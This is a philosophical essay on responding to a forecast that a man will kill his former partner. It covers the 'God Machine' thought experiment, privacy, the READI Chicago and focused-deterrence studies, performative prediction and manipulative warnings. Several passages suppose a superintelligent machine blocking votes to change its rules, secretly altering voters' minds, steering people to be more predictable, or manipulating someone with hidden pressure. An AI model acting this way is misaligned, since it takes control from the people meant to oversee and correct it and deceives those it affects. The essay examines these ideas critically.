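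They think the lost freedom has some value and call the machine's interference bad in itself, so they limit it to preventing something worse. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the arguments, quotes them as saying that any loss would be outweighed because "there are no victims suffering from serious crimes". That is hard to dispute for murder, if the machine takes away only the ability to commit it.

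### Changing a decision halfway through

Young also asks whether the God Machine makes sense, given how beliefs, desires and intentions normally fit together. The worry might arise, for example, if Martin wants to punish Claire for leaving, believes he can get away with it, and decides to kill her on Friday. If the machine deletes only the decision, his desire and belief remain, and he may make it again a minute later. If it also removes his desire to punish her, it changes much more of him than one decision.

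Martin, the would-be murderer in Savulescu and Persson's story, feels a sudden revulsion. This makes the story easier to understand, because people do recoil from their own plans without being able to say why. But the machine causes the revulsion, and Martin goes on believing that it was his own, so he would be badly deceived about his own character. A man who knew he had been about to kill someone might get help or move to another city, but Martin would carry on as before.

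Sparrow (2013), in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, draws on Jürgen Habermas to explain why altering a person's brain directly differs from moral education. A teacher who tells a child why hitting is wrong has to offer reasons, and the child may one day answer with better ones. A machine that adjusts brain cells treats the person as an object to work on. Sparrow thinks the difference matters even if both methods leave the brain in the same state. On this view, Martin's brother, who might persuade him over the phone not to kill Claire, would respect him in a way the machine does not.

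Sparrow makes an exception for people who choose to alter themselves. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?* (2021) goes further and argues that directly changing a person's moral emotions "silences" that person to some extent, even with consent, because it bypasses their reasoning. That seems too strong, because a drinker who takes a drug that makes alcohol repellent has usually thought hard about it first, and the drug helps him do what he decided. The God Machine would help Martin in the same way if he had asked to be connected, but not if someone else had connected him.

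### Who decides what counts as a grave wrong?

In the 2012 story, people disagree about whether the God Machine should stop adultery or cheating in exams. The machine decides to block only acts that would send someone to prison, so the prisons close. That rule is much too broad. Under the American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, anyone who sheltered an escaped slave faced up to six months in prison. A God Machine running at the time would have changed the minds of everyone who meant to help.

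Harris doubts that any machine able to make such judgements would keep to its original list. He imagines it concluding that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineering all future children to be blind and unable to feel sexual pleasure. He argues that, by Persson and Savulescu's reasoning, those children would be no less free, since they would never know what they were missing. The example is far-fetched, but a machine could do something like this even if its goal were to help people, because it could predict their behaviour perfectly and still misjudge which acts are wrong.

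Persson and Savulescu answer that an elected assembly could regularly review the machine. Members would decide borderline cases and might prohibit an act if people began committing it often. Some prohibitions would be permanent, such as those on killing and torturing innocent people who have not consented, and some acts would be permanently allowed. The machine would interfere if members were about to vote to change any of these permanent rules. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit by pointing out that democracies make terrible mistakes, and give Germany in 1933 as their example.

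Germany's present constitution has permanent provisions too, and no parliament can lawfully abolish its protection of human dignity. But a German politician can still argue and vote for abolishing it, then lose in court, whereas the God Machine would stop her from finishing the thought. The machine would also make any mistake in the original list permanent. If the first assembly decided that an embryo is an innocent person, the machine would prevent abortions for ever, and no later assembly would be able to decide otherwise.

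Price and Vold worry about machines that police human values. They want powerful machines to behave better than people do, and such machines might discourage lapses that people now take for granted, such as favouring their own group over strangers. The machines might be so good at this, they write, "that we don't notice the fences". Their less exotic example is an AI that allocates health care more fairly than people do, but takes away some of the discretion that senior doctors now have.

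A machine with better values than ours would probably prevent more than murder, torture and rape. In the 2012 paper, the threshold is serious damage to the interests of any being that can feel, which appears to include animals. A God Machine could reasonably conclude that it must stop people from slaughtering pigs. Some readers would welcome that, and they may be right. But people who agreed to the machine because it would prevent murder would find that they had also given up some of their choice about what to eat.

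### Privacy

The God Machine has to read everyone's thoughts, including those of innocent people, to find the people who intend harm. The United Nations counted about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, so to prevent them all the machine would have had to monitor more than 17,000 people for each killing.

Persson and Savulescu reply that an all-knowing God would also see every thought, yet nobody complains that God violates their privacy. They conclude that perhaps people have no right to privacy for the machine to violate.

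Some people have objected to God watching them. In his memoir *The Words*, Jean-Paul Sartre recalls that he burned a rug as a boy while playing with matches, felt God's gaze on him, and was furious at the indiscretion. Many believers also trust God for reasons that don't apply to a computer, which someone might copy, hack or take over. Even a perfectly discreet machine would change how people think. Someone who knows that a computer is checking her angry thoughts may be afraid to think a grievance through, even though that is often how people get over one.

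This is a serious drawback, but many people would reasonably accept it if the machine prevented nearly every murder and rape. The machine is harder to justify when compared with a milder system. A lock on Claire's door requires information about who is outside and perhaps what he is carrying, but not about what 17,000 other people think of their former partners.

### The kind master

Sparrow argues that the machine would make people unfree even if it never interfered with them. He uses an example from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a slave has a kind master who could thwart his every plan but never does. The slave is still not free, because he lives as he likes only while his master allows it. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to someone's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. The God Machine could use the same technique on any motive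 people have, so Sparrow concludes that it "removes their freedom altogether".

Some characters in the 2012 story value complete freedom so highly that they take extra courses to rid themselves of bad intentions, so the machine will never need to change them. Savulescu and Persson say that these people remain completely free. Pettit's view implies that they do not, because they resemble a slave who behaves so well that his master never has to correct him.

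"Altogether" is an exaggeration, since a person whom the machine leaves alone can do far more than a prisoner can. Nor does every power to interfere dominate people, in Pettit's view. A state can tax and arrest its citizens without dominating them if they share control of it on equal terms. Whether the God Machine dominates people therefore depends on whether they control it, and an assembly does not fully control a machine that can change its members' minds.

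Sparrow also asks who could be trusted to build it. A government could use the same technology to make its opponents docile, and that would probably be easier than making them good. A society would need strong democratic institutions to take that risk safely, and Sparrow suspects that a society with such institutions could deal with its worst problems without altering anyone's brain. His argument is persuasive for war and terrorism, which he thinks have mainly political and economic causes, but it is weaker for the killing of former partners, which men still commit in countries with good institutions.

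### Making the act impossible instead

A protector can also make the killing physically impossible and leave Martin's mind alone. Some legal scholars call this technological management. After attackers drove into pedestrians on two London bridges in 2017, the authorities put up barriers between the road and the pavement. Courts make some convicted drunk drivers fit a device that stops the car from starting if they have been drinking. Measures like these remove the option of breaking the law, whereas a threat of punishment gives people a reason to obey it.

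Locking a door is usually more respectful than altering a person's decision. Martin would know that something had stopped him. He could be ashamed, ask for help, or complain to a court that the machine had wrongly classified him as dangerous. If the machine had changed his mind, he would not know there was anything to complain about. The lock also does not interfere with his feelings about Claire. But it works only where there is a door, and Martin might meet her on a path by the river.

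Some writers worry that people who cannot do wrong will forget why it is wrong. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2016) imagines an ancient Athens whose laws guide everyone so smoothly that citizens hardly notice them. The Athenians nearly always behave well, but they cannot explain what is good about it. It would be a real loss if machines that managed all of moral life had this effect on people. The effect is much less likely if machines prevent only murder, because people would still have to decide every day whether to be honest or kind. Most people also understand that murder is wrong without ever having seriously considered committing one.

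Protest is a harder case, because making it impossible to break an unjust law can also prevent people from protesting the law by breaking it. In 1955 Rosa Parks was sitting just behind the white section of a bus in Montgomery, Alabama. When the white seats filled up, the driver told her to move, and she was arrested for refusing. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov (2013) suggests that a more efficient bus, with sensors and automatic seat allocation, would have prevented the confrontation by never letting her sit there. The law would still have been unjust, but there would have been no arrest to start a boycott.

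People also need to break some rules to find out that the rules are bad. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, argued in 2013 that American states would hardly have legalised marijuana or same-sex marriage if the police had always enforced the earlier laws perfectly. Nobody would have used the drug or seen a same-sex couple, so voters would have had little reason to change their minds.

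Neither argument shows that anyone needs to be able to murder Claire, since no reform depends on it and nobody has to try murder to learn whether the ban is good. But both arguments are strong reasons to keep the list of blocked acts very short and to leave out anything that reasonable people disagree about.

Even a ban on killing innocent people has hard cases. In July 1944 Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb under a conference table to kill Hitler. Hitler survived, but four other people died, including a stenographer. A God Machine with a fixed rule against killing the innocent might have changed Stauffenberg's mind to save the stenographer. A very wise machine would make an exception, but that would require the discretion that worried Harris.

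### What accuracy and consent can repair

The benevolent superintelligence in Martin's case predicts people accurately, which resolves only some of these objections. Others depend on whether people have authorised the machine and can withdraw their permission.

| Objection | Does accurate prediction answer it? | Does permission that people can withdraw answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| It may change people who would not have killed | Yes | No, though people might accept the risk |
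| It reads everyone's mind | No | Yes, for those who agreed |
| It has a master's power over people | No | Yes, if they can really switch it off |
| It may block acts that are not wrong | No, because that takes moral judgement | Partly, because people can correct the list |
| It removes the freedom to fall | No | Yes, for those who chose to give it up |
| The person refrains for reasons that are not their own | No | Largely, if they asked for it |

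A vote every five years on whether to keep the God Machine would not be enough to control it. A machine that can change minds unnoticed could change how people vote, and they would feel just as sure of their decision either way. A benevolent machine would not do this, but voters could not check whether it had. Permission would mean more if the machine could not alter the minds of the people who controlled the switch. Those people would then be the only ones still able to commit murder, so the public would need to choose them carefully and replace them often. Locks are easier to control, because people with unaltered minds can see what the locks do and vote to remove them.

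It also matters who consents to the machine. A majority can impose laws on people who voted against them, and Savulescu and Persson would also let a majority impose the God Machine on criminals. But people who oppose a law can go on disagreeing with it, whereas the machine could change what they think. That is a good reason to require each person's own consent before a machine alters their mind, except perhaps when nothing else would save a life.

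Claire can fit a lock to her own door without asking Martin, and remove it whenever she likes. A machine could change Martin's decisions with his consent only if he agreed before he wanted to kill her. He might well agree today, while the idea of killing her would still appal him, but someone would have to tell him about the prediction.

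## Can a prediction be used to help or warn instead of to restrain?

The gentlest response to the forecast about Martin would be to offer him help, or to tell him what the forecaster expects and let him act on it. Researchers in Chicago have tested offering help to men at unusually high risk of shooting someone or being shot.

### Jobs and therapy in Chicago

The Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI Chicago) offered men 18 months of paid work combined with cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice the automatic thoughts behind their bad decisions and practise responding differently. The men did jobs such as cleaning parks, spent three mornings a week in group sessions, and earned a $25 gift card for each session. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, 2023) randomly offered places to about half of 2,456 men and compared the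 two groups using 20 months of police records.

The program found the men in three ways. An algorithm used police records to predict who would become a victim of gun violence or be arrested for it. Outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods chose other men, and the program found a smaller group among men leaving jail or on parole.

The predictions were good by the standards of this field. Men in the control group were shot or killed 11 times per 100 men over the 20 months, 52 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. About 16% of the control group were recorded as a victim or suspect in a violent gun crime within 18 months. The true figure is probably higher, since only 5% of non-fatal shootings in the city in 2016 led to an arrest.

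A job offer based on a forecast like this is much easier to justify than detention, because a man who would never have shot anyone still gets a wage, and he can refuse the offer. But each place costs about $52,000.

Of the men offered the program, 55% started it. The figure was 78% for men chosen by outreach workers, 60% for those leaving jail or on parole, and 37% for those the algorithm picked, largely because outreach workers could not find many of them.

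The researchers had decided in advance to judge READI mainly by an index of serious violence, which combined arrests for shootings and killings, shootings and killings in which a participant was the victim, and arrests for other serious violent crimes. Among participants, the index fell by 0.049 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.26).

Arrests for shootings and killings fell much more, by 65%, or 2.2 fewer for every 100 participants. If READI had no effect, a difference that large would turn up by chance about 5% of the time, or 13% after adjusting for the three outcomes tested. Participants were victims of 12% fewer shootings and killings and had 11% more arrests for other serious violence, but both estimates are so imprecise that either true effect could be an increase or a decrease.

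READI seems to have worked best for the men whom outreach workers chose. Their arrests for shootings and killings fell by 79% (adjusted p = 0.03), and they were victims 43% less often (adjusted p = 0.08). The improvement came from the men whom the algorithm also rated as high-risk, so people and algorithms may choose better together than separately. Bhatt and colleagues call this comparison exploratory and could not explain it. The outreach workers tended to leave out men who were still intent on revenge, who are presumably among the most dangerous.

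People can fairly summarise these results in different ways. The UChicago Crime Lab's *Community Violence Intervention* page reports that READI appears to reduce involvement in shootings and homicides, while Arnold Ventures, one of the trial's funders, emphasises that it had no statistically significant effect on serious violence overall. Arnold Ventures' summary is the safer scientific conclusion because it concerns the outcome the researchers chose in advance. But shootings do so much damage that the estimated benefit was at least $182,000 per participant (p = 0.03), so a city could reasonably pay for READI despite the uncertainty.

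The latest follow-up, *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025), draws on interviews with 99 current and former participants. One man, called Tony in the paper, had watched his father beat his mother daily and "equated physical abuse with love". He later abused women himself, and now says that nobody should ever hit a woman. His account is relevant to Claire, but it can't show that READI changed him. The researchers also found former participants partly through outreach workers who had stayed in touch with them, so the interviews probably overrepresent people who did well. The original team planned to report results after 40 months, but the Crime Lab's page listed none in July 2026.

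Even a 65% reduction, READI's most optimistic overall estimate, would not be enough to protect Claire. If a job and therapy had that effect on Martin, the chance that he kills her would fall from 95% to about 33%. Outreach workers sometimes needed months to win a man's trust, and under the forecast they would have at most one month with Martin. This kind of help suits a moderate risk that lasts for years, so Martin would need something else as well.

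### Warning people that the police are watching

Focused deterrence adds a threat to the offer of help. Police, social workers and local residents meet the people they think are most likely to be violent. They warn these people that the authorities are watching and will act against any further violence, and offer help with things like work, housing or treatment. The approach began in Boston in the 1990s as a way to stop gangs shooting each other.

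Braga, Turchan and Weisburd (2026), in *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, combined 50 controlled evaluations and found that crime fell by 23% relative to the comparison groups. In the nine randomised trials, the reduction was 16%. The smaller figure is more trustworthy, because police often start focused deterrence programs when violence is unusually high and might have fallen anyway. An earlier review, *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (2021), included 24 studies, none of them randomised.

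The 2026 review also reports that many programs had trouble delivering the approach as designed and keeping it going. It is also unclear which part prevents the violence, since the same people get the threat, the offer of help and the pressure from their neighbours. The largest effects were on violence by gangs and similar groups, whose members can restrain each other, but Martin is not in a gang.

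A large English trial should help settle how well the approach works outside America. According to the Youth Endowment Fund's *Focused Deterrence*, researchers had randomly assigned 2,976 people in five cities by August 2025. The program ended in March 2026, and the results are due in late 2027. The interim report, by Brennan, McPherson and colleagues (2026), covers only how the program ran. Staff found it hard to make the threat convincing when courts took so long to hear cases. Sites led by violence reduction units (local partnerships of public services) got more people to accept help but warned them less consistently. Police-led sites emphasized structure and compliance more.

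Police in High Point, North Carolina, have used focused deterrence against men who abuse their partners. The police choose these men based on their records, so Martin would not be on the list. The threat of prison may also mean little to him, since some men who kill a former partner kill themselves right afterwards.

### When people learn the forecast about themselves

In 2013, police officers and a social worker visited Robert McDaniel, a Chicago man with only minor arrests. They warned him that he ranked high on the Strategic Subject List, which could not show whether he would shoot someone or be shot. The journalist Matt Stroud reported in 2021 that neighbours who saw the visit suspected McDaniel of being an informant. He was later shot twice, which he blames on the visit. His case shows how a warning could help cause the violence it is meant to prevent, though one case can't prove that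 he is right.

If Martin's friends heard about the forecast, they might drop him, and he might lose his job and blame Claire for that too. The forecast would then be self-fulfilling, meaning it would help make itself true. But he might instead be so appalled by it that he gives his car keys to his brother and asks a doctor for help. The forecast would then be self-defeating, like a traffic report that a road is empty, which leads so many drivers to take the road that it fills up.

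In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are impossible because people react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecaster can allow for those reactions. They distinguished a private prediction, which nobody else hears, from a public one, which can change what happens. They looked for a public prediction that would still come true after people had reacted to it.

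Suppose that the higher the number Martin hears, the more he does to stop himself. If the forecaster announces a probability P, the chance that he kills Claire becomes

R(P) = 0.95 − 0.9P

| Chance the forecaster announces to Martin | Chance that he then kills Claire |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 20% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 95% | 9.5% |

An announcement of 95% would be badly wrong, but 50% would be exactly right. Some correct number must exist as long as the true chance changes smoothly with the announced one. The true chance can't be lower than an announced 0% or higher than an announced 100%, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

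Without that smoothness, there may be no correct number to announce. Suppose Martin ignores any figure below 50%, so his chance of killing stays at 90%. If he hears 50% or more, he gets help and the chance drops to 10%. Every announcement is then wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing its predictions partly at random. With many men like Martin, it could tell half of them 49.9% and the other half 50%. Half of all the men would then kill, in line with the average forecast, but no man would have learned his real chance.

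Finding the correct number also takes a lot of information. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know how far people will believe the forecast. A superintelligence might be able to judge this for Martin, but it would have to know how he responds to bad news about himself, and he may never have had to respond to such news before.

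Computer scientists study these problems as performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain that a forecaster making such predictions can achieve accuracy either by learning how people behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy might therefore make Martin more dangerous, because a man who is certain to kill is easier to predict than one who is wavering.

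Accuracy is also the wrong goal for a warning. In the example, Claire is about five times as likely to die after the correct announcement of 50% as after the incorrect announcement of 95%. Perdomo similarly concludes that accurate predictions of this kind are always achievable but often undesirable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors predict illnesses partly to prevent them. Nobody thinks a doctor has failed when a patient stops smoking and stays well.

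The forecaster can get the better result without lying to Martin. It can tell him that there was a 95% chance he would kill Claire if nobody spoke to him, which remains true whatever he does next. The difficulty returns if he asks what the chance is now. If the forecaster answers 9.5%, he may relax and cancel his appointment with the doctor, and then 9.5% is too low. The forecaster could instead decline to give a new figure, or answer that the chance depends on whether he keeps the appointment.

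### Telling him or stopping him silently

A machine that delays Martin's bus so that he never meets Claire gives him no reason to change and no chance to object. If it instead tells him about the forecast, he can check the facts behind it, dispute it, or ask his brother to stay with him for the month. Telling him also gives him the fair chance to avoid restraint that Hart thought the law should give people. This is a strong argument for telling a man who has not decided anything.

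The argument is weaker for the five men in a hundred who would never have killed. A lock they never touch does them no harm, but learning that a very accurate forecaster expects them to commit murder could be devastating, and some might never trust themselves again. People sometimes prefer not to know such things. For example, most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, choose not to be tested. But Martin has much less claim to be left in ignorance than they do, because they cannot prevent the disease, whereas he can refrain from killing Claire, and her life depends on what he does.

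A measure can be silent without disrespecting Martin. If Claire moves, nobody has to tell him, because he has no right to know where she lives. Silence is harder to defend when the measure changes his own life, for example if the machine arranges for his employer to send him abroad. He would make plans around the posting without knowing its real purpose.

Dean, who has told friends that he will kill his former wife and has bought a knife, might use a warning to plan better. He could leave his phone at home, pay cash for a second knife, and wait until the authorities lose interest. Suppose 100 men will attack if nobody warns them, and last-moment protection fails 1% of the time against men who don't know about it. Without a warning, one victim dies on average. If 60 of the men give up after a warning, but the other 40 learn enough from it to raise the failure rate to 5%, the average doubles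 to two deaths even though most of the men were dissuaded.

The police could tell Dean that they know what he is planning but leave out details that would help him, such as how they know or how they would stop him. If he would exploit even that warning, the forecaster should probably say nothing. Dean would have only a weak complaint that it had prejudged him a second time, by predicting how he would respond to a warning, because he already knows what he intends to do and needs no forecast to reconsider it. Martin would gain much more from a warning, because he would learn something about himself that he does not already know.

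### A warning that almost always works

A superintelligence could try thousands of wordings on a detailed model of Martin and choose one that would stop him 999 times in 1,000. It might wait until he was tired and lonely, then speak in a voice like his dead father's. Many people would call this manipulation even if every word were true.

A high success rate does not by itself make a warning manipulative. Nearly every driver who hears that the bridge ahead has collapsed will turn round, but they still decide for themselves, because the collapse is an excellent reason to stop. The warning to Martin is more suspicious if the same technique would have worked just as well with a false message, because then something other than the truth persuades him.

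Philosophers disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator considers mistaken. On his account, a machine that makes Martin feel as horrified by killing as he ought to feel has not manipulated him, however cleverly it did so. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. On their account, the father's voice is manipulative if Martin does not realise why the machine chose it.

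The second account fits the worry about agency better. A machine that relies on hidden pressure comes close to altering Martin's mind directly, even though he hears its words.

The machine can roughly predict what he would do in response to each sentence or to silence, so whatever it chooses will steer him. It can still limit itself to true and relevant reasons, give him time to talk to his brother, and explain how it chose its words if he asks. It would be odd to object if it chose, from the warnings that meet those conditions, the one most likely to save Claire.

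These limits might make the warning less effective. Suppose an honest warning leaves a 9.5% chance that Martin will try to kill Claire, and a manipulative one leaves 0.1%. If the warning were her only protection, it would be hard to tell her that Martin's right to an honest conversation justified the difference. But if she also has a lock on her door that fails only once in 1,000 attempts, even after Martin has heard the warning, her chance of dying is about 1 in 10,000 with the honest warning and 1 in a million with the manipulative one. If her death is a thousand times as bad as a month in custody, the added risk from the honest warning is about as bad as three days in custody for Martin. Some people would rather spend three days in custody than have a machine secretly use their grief to change their mind.
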